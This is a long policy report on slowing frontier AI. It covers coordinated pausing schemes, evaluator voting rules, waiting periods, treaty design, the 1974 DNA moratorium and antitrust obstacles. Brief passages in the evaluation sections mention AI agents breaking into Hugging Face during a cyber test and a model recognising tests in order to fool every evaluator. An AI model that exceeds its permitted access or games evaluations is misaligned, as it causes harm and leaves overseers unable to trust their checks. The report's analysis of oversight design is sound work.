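Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate in January, following the midterm elections. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that voters showed in those elections that they were unhappy about AI. A spokesperson for Senator Chuck Schumer has promised that AI will be a top priority. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects a veto and thinks Republican support is possible but unlikely. Parthasarathy is more hopeful because she believes Republicans have seen what inaction led to.

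The Sanders and Casar bill therefore has little chance of becoming law in the next two years. A power to block training would also require the White House to change its position or many Republicans in Congress to break with it. Congress could attach a narrower measure to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days.

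The most plausible new law is one based on the Accord. The Accord says that as the technology evolves "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Trump would find it awkward to veto commitments he signed himself. Such a law could require outside audits at every frontier developer and penalise companies that mislead the auditors. It would not give anyone the power to halt a model unless Congress added that power.

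Democrats can take some steps without Trump's signature. From January their committee chairs can demand documents and make executives testify under oath. They could ask OpenAI how often its safety committee has stopped a release, or ask the Commerce Department what evidence it had against Fable 5.

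## How would a coordinated pause be started and ended?

Even a government with the power to block a training run would need a procedure for pausing several developers together. When one developer finds something alarming, someone has to tell the others, the others have to stop comparable work, and someone later has to decide that it is safe to resume. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a scheme covering all of these steps.

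### From a failed test to a restart

The scheme has five steps:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, withholds them from release, restricts access to any already on sale and holds back related research papers.
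3. The developer or an intermediary tells the other developers, who take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Work resumes once the developers have reached a safety threshold.

A coordinated pause starts when a particular model fails an evaluation, rather than on a set date like a general moratorium, so developers know what they have to fix. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

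The hard part is defining failure and deciding which other models are "similar", and Alaga and Schuett leave both open. Suppose an OpenAI model fails a test for cyberattacks while Google is training a smaller model on much the same code. If similarity depends on size, Google can continue and may reach the same capability a few months later. If it depends on training data, nearly every frontier developer has to stop. Each company will argue for the definition that lets it continue, so they need to agree on one before the first model fails a test.

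Developers can also train a model to pass the tests, so Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some test questions private. The model on sale may differ from the one evaluators examined, as happened with GPT-4 in 2023. An auditor could catch this by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights before and after release.

Testing can create the danger it is meant to detect. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists may make a pathogen more harmful to study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. A scheme that begins with tests therefore needs a secure place to run them.

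### Four ways to organise it

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, from public pressure to legal compulsion.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the others | Who decides on a restart | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer for itself | A developer keeps a bad result quiet |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | The developers together | A developer pays the penalty and carries on |
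| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Developers refuse to give one body so much power |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | The law comes too late, or the regulator doesn't use it |

The pauses of summer 2026 resembled the voluntary version, since nobody could make a third company join OpenAI and Anthropic. Restarting is also a weak point. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without any commitment, developers whose models passed will want to resume before the one whose model failed. Once one company resumes, the others have a reason to follow.

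A pausing agreement would be a contract, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes. Courts usually make a party that breaks a contract pay compensation and seldom force it to do what it promised, so a developer could choose to break the agreement and pay the penalty. The gain from a lead in AI could be many billions of dollars, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. Antitrust risk is greatest when rivals agree directly with each other to hold back work. It should be lower if each developer deals only with an auditor, and lower still if a statute requires the pause.

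Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor comes closest to being an effective option that companies might accept. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, now called METR. METR now has a team inside Anthropic. To become a mutual auditor, it would also need access to the other developers, their permission to pass on warnings, and a promise from each to stop when warned. No frontier developer has announced such a promise.

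Using several auditors would spread the power, but they would apply different tests and might disagree about what counts as failure. Having several auditors would also make the scheme easier to abuse. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up, while a leading developer might dishonestly trigger one to delay its competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would have to cooperate to fake an alarm.

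They think the law should eventually require developers to pause, because someone with democratic authority should decide how to respond to a threat to public safety. That seems right, but passing such a law would take years in most countries. Developers could first sign a contract with a mutual auditor, and legislators could learn from it which definitions work.

### How many evaluators should have to agree?

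A regulator would probably want more than one auditor's opinion, so the auditors would need to vote. Suppose five auditors examine each new model and make their mistakes independently. Each recognises a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5 per cent of the time.

If any one of the five can stop work, a safe model gets through only when all five clear it. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the rule halts about 23 per cent of safe models. A dangerous model gets through only when all five miss it, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The same method gives the results for stricter rules.

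| Evaluators needed to stop work | Safe models halted | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 0.001% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | Almost none | 41% |

In a coordinated pause, one flagged model stops every developer. If the industry submits 24 safe models a year, the first rule would halt it five or six times a year, and developers would soon leave the scheme. Requiring a majority of three would reduce mistaken halts to about one every 36 years.

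False alarms also make true ones less believable, a problem Alaga and Schuett liken to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If one model in 100 is dangerous, only 4 per cent of halts under the first rule would involve a dangerous model, compared with about 31 per cent when two evaluators must agree and 90 per cent when three must.

Requiring a majority misses more than 850 times as many dangerous models as the first rule. The best rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless stop. If one model in 100 is dangerous, requiring two evaluators is better than requiring three when a miss is more than about 260 times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring only one is better still when a miss is more than about 45,000 times as bad. Someone who fears human extinction will easily accept the second ratio, while someone who fears a cyberattack that would cost about as much as the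 pause should prefer a majority. So negotiators may disagree about the voting rule because they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

#### When evaluators share a blind spot

Real evaluators' mistakes would be correlated, because they would use many of the same tests and read the same research. A model that recognised a test could fool all five at once.

Suppose 5 per cent of dangerous models have a danger that no existing test looks for, while each evaluator still catches 90 per cent of dangerous models overall. The first rule would then miss about 5 per cent of dangerous models instead of 1 in 100,000, and a majority rule would miss 5.1 per cent. If all five evaluators ran the same test and always read it the same way, they would do no better than one evaluator under any voting rule, missing 10 per cent of dangerous models and halting 5 per cent of safe ones. Adding a new kind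 of test would therefore help more than adding a sixth evaluator who uses the old one.

Specialists are a different case. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch every station is asked, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the launch. The rule works partly because the stations check different things, so the weather team shouldn't help outvote the engine team. If one AI evaluator specialises in biology and another in cyberattacks, each should likewise be able to stop work over a danger that the others can't assess.

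#### The unilateralist's curse

The first rule's high rate of false alarms is an example of a more general problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each acts on her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even if everyone cares only about the common good. The person who most overestimates the step's value can take it alone, just as the most pessimistic evaluator decides for everybody when any evaluator can halt work.

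The curse applies at least as strongly to developers. Without an agreement, work on a dangerous system stops only if every company able to build it decides to stop. This is the rule in the last row of the table.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. The principle counts against both a lone evaluator who halts a safe model and a lone developer who builds a dangerous one. The developer's mistake is probably worse, because an industry can recover from a needless pause.

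One compromise would let any evaluator stop work for ten days but require three to extend the stop. On the original assumptions, work on 23 per cent of safe models would stop for up to ten days, and work on about 0.1 per cent would stop for longer. The other four evaluators could use the ten days to examine what the first had found, which might make them less likely to miss a real danger than if they simply voted.

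### Stops that need no decision

Evaluators under pressure may hesitate to vote for a pause that costs billions. A rule that automatically starts the pause avoids this. Stock exchanges use such rules, called circuit breakers. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the advantage is that the exchanges chose these thresholds while everyone was calm.

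A stock market circuit breaker depends on a price that everyone can see and an exchange that can halt trading. AI has no comparable public measure of danger, and no single body controls all the data centres. Automatic rules can also make people rush to act before they are triggered. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because investors appeared to be selling early for fear that a halt would trap them. Developers who saw a capability limit approaching might likewise hurry to start their largest training runs.

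A waiting period avoids the measurement problem because it lasts a set time. Under the rule Anthropic announced on 30 November, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Earlier in November, METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so the process that the wait would slow is already under way.

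Amodei wants the law to set an initial industry-wide wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Safety research would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers could therefore study a new model during the wait and use it to improve safeguards.

#### How much time a wait buys

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is scornful of the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, and waiting 60 days would add 360.

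Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

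Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar results for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait covers every small improvement. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

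A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, an agency would have to set the wait at nearly six months to gain a full year.

The effect of a pause also depends on which work stops. Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks but continued its research. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Under the same model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

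#### The case against a fixed number

A fixed waiting period does not in itself make a model safer, whether it lasts 14 days or 90. It is the same length for harmless and dangerous models, and it ends whether or not anyone has found out which kind a model is. A developer could also weaken the rule by improving its models in many small steps, so that none is "significantly" more capable than the last, or by declaring that a model was still in training while staff used it.

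Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors have to do the same. Häggström's more basic objection is that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Lifland thinks the 14-day delay is worth having and gives a company practice in a method it may need later, though he would make it longer.

The strongest argument for a fixed wait is that even a regulator with few experts could enforce it. Companies would also know in advance what to plan for. But 14 days may be too short for a thorough evaluation, let alone for fixing any problems found. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than its initial length, provided the agency can do so whenever the tests are unfinished or the results are bad. The pause would then start automatically, and the agency would decide when to end it based on the evidence.

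### How a pause should end

To end a pause, someone has to judge that the danger has passed. Alaga and Schuett suggest that before work resumes, a model should have to meet a higher standard than the one it failed, for example by passing harder and more varied tests. Without a margin like this, a developer could keep adjusting a dangerous model and resubmitting it until it passed by luck. Under the majority rule, such a model has a 0.9 per cent chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 16 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

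The restart itself can also be dangerous. If developers stop large training runs but keep improving their methods, the improvements all take effect at once when the pause ends. For example, if better methods halve the computing power needed each year, then after a two-year pause a training run of the old size would achieve what previously took four times as much computing power. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a pause to slow research on capabilities as well.

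*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how arms control and environmental treaties end. None of the treaties surveyed named a condition for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. Under the 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, either side could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, as the United States did in 2002.

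A pause on AI needs a way for a worried country to withdraw and a way to tell when the pause has succeeded. Finke compares possible conditions by how well they track the real risk, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily others can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it can expire before the danger has lessened.

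Progress in safety tracks the risk best, but it is harder to verify. In a trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An expert council that relied on the first result would have lifted a pause too early.

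A pause that ends only when AI stops causing incidents might never end, since one database counted 370 in 2025. A country or company that wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident deliberately. And a period without incidents from today's models would be little evidence of how more powerful ones would behave.

Finke recommends a combination for a treaty that limits the computing power used in training:

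- The limits last for five years, during which a new international organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them.
- If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the treaty for two years or let it end.
- A country may withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far, about four months. If a country outside the treaty began to build one, the members would have time to respond, though less if construction got faster or they noticed the site late.

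This plan sets limits before anyone knows exactly when to lift them, whereas the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began with research and left binding limits for later. Setting limits first makes sense when AI is advancing so quickly. Five years is about twenty times the longest initial wait Amodei suggested, which should give the organisation time to learn.

The plan's weakness is that the treaty expires if countries can't agree, so a country that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. If the limits instead stayed in force until everyone agreed to lift them, a country that wanted no further progress could keep them forever. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of countries could approve the next phase. This would remove any single country's veto, but choosing the subset would become the main fight in the negotiations. A better default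 might be a small, scheduled increase in the limit, which would still restrict developers without stopping them permanently.

### The moratorium of 1974

Biologists once started a voluntary pause and ended it within about seven months. They were concerned about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, lectured in Sicily in 1971 on linking DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people then argued about the hazards until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that researchers at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to make their concerns public.

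On 26 July 1974, Berg and a committee he had organised for the US National Academy of Sciences called for a moratorium in a letter. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent gene cloning, also signed.

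The scientists who called for the moratorium also asked for a conference to discuss the risks, so a review was planned from the start. *Trust in Science* reports that scientists refined the ban and partly lifted it when they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They allowed most experiments under precautions such as secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater. A few experiments remained banned.

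The pause probably worked because it was narrow and few laboratories could do the experiments. Biologists also knew whether they were joining a virus gene to a plasmid, while AI developers may not know whether their model is "similar" to one that failed. By the end of the moratorium, the scientists had containment measures to replace it. AI developers don't yet have safeguards they trust as much for their most capable systems.

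Scientists both called and lifted the moratorium, and the public that would have borne the risk had no vote. The scientists also had less money at stake than AI companies do. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes this comparison and argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

The letter had no legal force and relied on professional pressure. The guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in June 1976 applied only to research the agency funded, and private companies could choose whether to follow them. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, two months earlier. The moratorium also did not bind the Soviet Union, which was starting a secret programme to apply the new genetics to biological weapons. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had broken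 the treaty banning such weapons.

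## Can rival companies lawfully agree to slow down?

A pause among frontier developers faces a legal obstacle that the biologists of 1974 largely avoided. The developers compete for the same customers, and US antitrust law has restricted agreements between competitors since the Sherman Act of 1890. A pact to stop training or hold back models could break that law even if every company that signed it sincerely feared what it was building.

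### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the act forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The offence is the agreement, so a company may hold back a product for any reason it likes, and several may do so at once if each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that showed only that telephone companies had behaved alike. But a court can infer an unsigned agreement from messages, meetings, or conduct that would make no business sense for a company acting alone.

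Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which works in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, perhaps by creating a product none of them could make alone.
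3. The plaintiff shows that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. If the plaintiff can't, many courts then weigh the harm against the benefit.

Some agreements never get this hearing. Courts treat price fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output as illegal "per se", which means they don't ask why the companies did it. Judges have seen so many harmful agreements of these kinds that they no longer think it worth looking for a harmless one. When rivals jointly produce less, buyers pay more or go without, just as when rivals fix a price, and a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to produce less.

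The Supreme Court stated this rule and made an exception to it in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because colleges can't play football unless they agree on things like the size of the field. The NCAA still lost, because colleges could play without its television limits. AI developers already sell advanced AI without common limits, which weakens any argument that they need such limits to bring it to market.

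The rule of reason might not protect a pause either, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public, so defendants could not argue that it was too dangerous in their industry.

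Developers who defended a pause would be making a very similar argument. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. That may be right, but a collapsing building can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The difference is mainly scale, and the Court's 1978 reasoning did not depend on how many people an unsafe building might kill.

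### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

Felstead's main point is that the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. Developers need firm commitments, notice when a model fails, a way to verify that others have stopped, and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff's lawyer would treat the commitments as the agreement itself and the notices as communications between competitors. The verification and penalties would also resemble those of past cartels. In the 1990s, producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, reported their sales to each other every month, and a company that sold more than its share was supposed to buy from those that had sold less.

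Like AI developers, members of a cartel are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each member gains by secretly selling more. Antitrust law is designed to keep cartel members in that dilemma, so it also denies AI developers the tools they would need to escape their own.

The threat of liability can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company gets 3 if both pause and 2 if it races while the other pauses, so it does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause. Suppose a joint pause carries an expected legal cost of 1.5 for each company. Pausing together is then worth only 1.5, so each company would rather race even if it is certain that the other will pause.

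The cost could be large because private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. For example, if 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a six-month slowdown makes the service worth 10 per cent less to them, they lose $240 million. Tripled, that is $720 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay all of it. A leading developer could survive that, but its executives may worry more about the criminal law, under which an individual can get up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would probably not charge anyone over a public safety pact, but a company's lawyers can't promise that.

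The legal risk depends on the form of the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

**Independent pausing** carries the least antitrust risk, because there is no agreement. A company still takes some risk if it announces that it will stop when its rivals do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts that had told investors on a public call that it would stop undercutting its main rival if the rival did the same. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to pause if others verifiably did was conditional in the same way, but it is much easier to defend because Anthropic was also asking governments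 to help build the mechanism for such a pause.

**Separate contracts with a common auditor** are riskier. Each developer deals only with the auditor but promises to stop when a rival's model fails the auditor's tests, so in Felstead's view the contracts may work like a joint limit on output. Separate contracts don't prevent a court from finding a conspiracy. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple. Developers would have a better case for the rule of reason if the auditor was independent and its tests left little room for discretion. METR's work inside Anthropic doesn't raise this problem, because Anthropic hired METR without a matching promise from a rival. The problem could arise if METR worked inside several companies and told one to stop because of what it had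 seen at another.

**A formal pact** between developers carries the most legal risk because it would put a limit on output in writing. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that a court would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down together. The research agreement is legally safer, but a company could comply with it without slowing down at all.

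### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that the companies made an agreement, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They argue in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

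The plaintiffs' legal theory is sound, but their evidence of an agreement looks weak. They rely on the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay, and sharing his opinion doesn't amount to agreeing on a course of action. Altman's only firm promise was to let evaluators in, which doesn't reduce output, and neither he nor Musk named a limit or a date.

The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement, but that was a request to the government. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. So the request is probably protected, although a court could still use the statement as evidence of what the companies did next.

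Subscribers would also struggle to show a loss. They would have to identify a better product they would have received without the agreement, but Google announced Gemini 4 Argon 12 days after they sued. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay in November would support their claim better, though the companies can reply that each had its own reasons.

The July statement says that intense competitive pressure discourages any developer from slowing down on its own. If several developers later slow down at once, plaintiffs can cite this to argue that none would have done so without an assurance from the others. Courts accept conduct against a company's own interest as evidence of an agreement, so a developer that wants to pause should record why pausing makes sense for it even if its rivals don't pause.

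None of the four companies had responded to the allegations by 19 September, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. Even if the court dismisses it, the case shows how quickly talk of slowing down can lead to a lawsuit. Nearly all of the same companies now also face the suit that four nonprofits brought in November, which demands that they stop.

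### Do the companies need an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a request for a broader exemption that would let AI companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations, by contrast, would let rivals discuss a pause but not necessarily agree to one.

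Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in mid-September that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use the two together to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

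Other officials have said that existing law is enough, though they mean different things by it. Mondaq, a legal news site, collects their remarks:

- Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the present framework can accommodate coordination on safety. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, says that the law has never prohibited genuine cooperation on safety and security. But he also says companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products.
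- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, points to laws that already cover dangerous or defective products. On her view, a company with an unsafe model has a legal duty to fix it, whatever its rivals do.

None of the three said that an agreement to slow down would be legal. Their argument is persuasive when applied to sharing information about threats and testing each other's models. In 2025, without an exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Khan's argument also works well when a product is defective, but less well when a company's main fear is that a rival will build the dangerous system.

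The companies' case for more certainty is that Woodward can decide not to prosecute, but he can't stop a state attorney general or a subscriber from suing. Felstead argues that the prospect of years of litigation deters companies even from cooperation that a judge would eventually approve. That seems a fair description of how corporate lawyers behave, although companies that want to keep racing could also use antitrust as an excuse. When a company says the law prevents it from coordinating, outsiders can ask whether it has taken up Woodward's offer.

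Another argument is that a pause needs no exemption because it would increase output in the long run. Suppose AI companies would provide services worth $1 trillion a year for 20 years, or $20 trillion in total, unless a catastrophe ended the industry near the start. A six-month halt to all training and sales would cost $0.5 trillion, so it would increase expected output if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the companies stopped only new training and kept selling existing models, the loss might be a tenth as large, and a reduction of more than 0.25 points would be enough. This defence avoids the problem in the engineers' case because it relies on a benefit to buyers in the same market and doesn't weigh safety against competition.

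Reducing the danger from AI is a good argument for a pause, but a risky one to rely on in court. A judge who treated the pause as illegal per se would not consider this argument. Under the rule of reason, the companies would have to prove how much the pause reduced the danger, which experts disagree about. In 1940, the Supreme Court refused to consider a similar justification from oil companies, which said they had bought surplus petrol to save the market from ruinous competition.

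Independent opinion mostly falls between the companies and their critics. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of unnamed antitrust experts on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and because judges might then have to consider any social goal a company put forward. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

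### What each remedy would protect

| Remedy | Would it cover a pause? | Federal enforcers | States and private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | If the Justice Department approves the plan | Unlikely to sue | Can still sue |
| New agency guidance | If the agencies say so | Unlikely to sue while it lasts | Can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Probably not, unless Congress amends it | Must meet the rule of reason | Must meet the rule of reason |
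| Narrow statutory exemption | Only if Congress includes pauses | Can't sue over exempt conduct | The same, if Congress also overrides state law |
| Legal duty to pause | Yes | Little basis to sue | Little basis to sue |

A business review letter is the quickest option. A company describes what it plans to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 the department offered to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days, and it cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about making antibody treatments. That plan was meant to increase output, so it is a poor precedent for a pause. But a developer could ask about a specific arrangement, such as contracts with a common auditor, and the answer would show how far Woodward's confidence in existing law is justified.

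Guidance would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The withdrawn guidelines would not have helped much. They offered a "safety zone" to joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as substitutes, so a pause would qualify more easily if it left three capable rivals at work, but it would also be much more likely to fail. A 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks is a better model for exchanging threat data, though Mondaq notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. Judges may find guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it, and a new administration can withdraw it.

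The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, goes further because it binds the courts. They must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standard-setting bodies, and those that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, and most agreements that restrict their other research. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a defined danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Courts would then weigh the merits of a pause, but companies would still have to persuade them that safety counts as a benefit to competition.

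The act's provisions on standards may soon matter, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A body that published tests would probably be lawful if its procedures were open and balanced. One that told its members when to stop training would raise the same legal questions as a pact. Companies can abuse even ordinary standard-setting. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code.

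A narrow antitrust exemption could remove the risk of litigation for the conduct it covers. Congress passed one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI. The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent a risk from frontier models. That would cover a warning that a model had failed a test, but probably not a promise to stop work after the warning. Congress would have to add protection for such promises, which is the part Hawley and Ferguson distrust most. A regulator can't grant the exemption, because only Congress can change the Sherman Act.

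If the law instead required developers to stop at a specified threshold, most of the problem would disappear because, as Felstead says, a company that obeys a legal mandate is not conspiring with anyone. Joint lobbying is protected, so companies may lawfully work together to ask Congress for a pause that they could not safely write into a contract.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model's release or use, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. A developer that obeyed the order would be protected from antitrust claims, but its rivals would have no duty to stop similar work. If they agreed among themselves to stop, their agreement would again be subject to Section 1. To support a coordinated pause, the statute would need to let a single order cover comparable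 models at every company.

### Europe and the car emissions cartel

An exemption from Congress would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement about diesel cars. Daimler had also taken part but avoided a fine by reporting it. Over several years, the carmakers' engineers had met to discuss the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from exhaust. They agreed on tank sizes and let each other know that none would clean its exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone, without price fixing, as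 a cartel.

AI developers would say that their aim is the opposite, because the carmakers held back a technology that would have made cars cleaner. But a pause could hold back useful safety technology along with dangerous capabilities. The case also shows that meetings between engineers can be enough for a large fine. The Commission did accept some of what the carmakers had discussed, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

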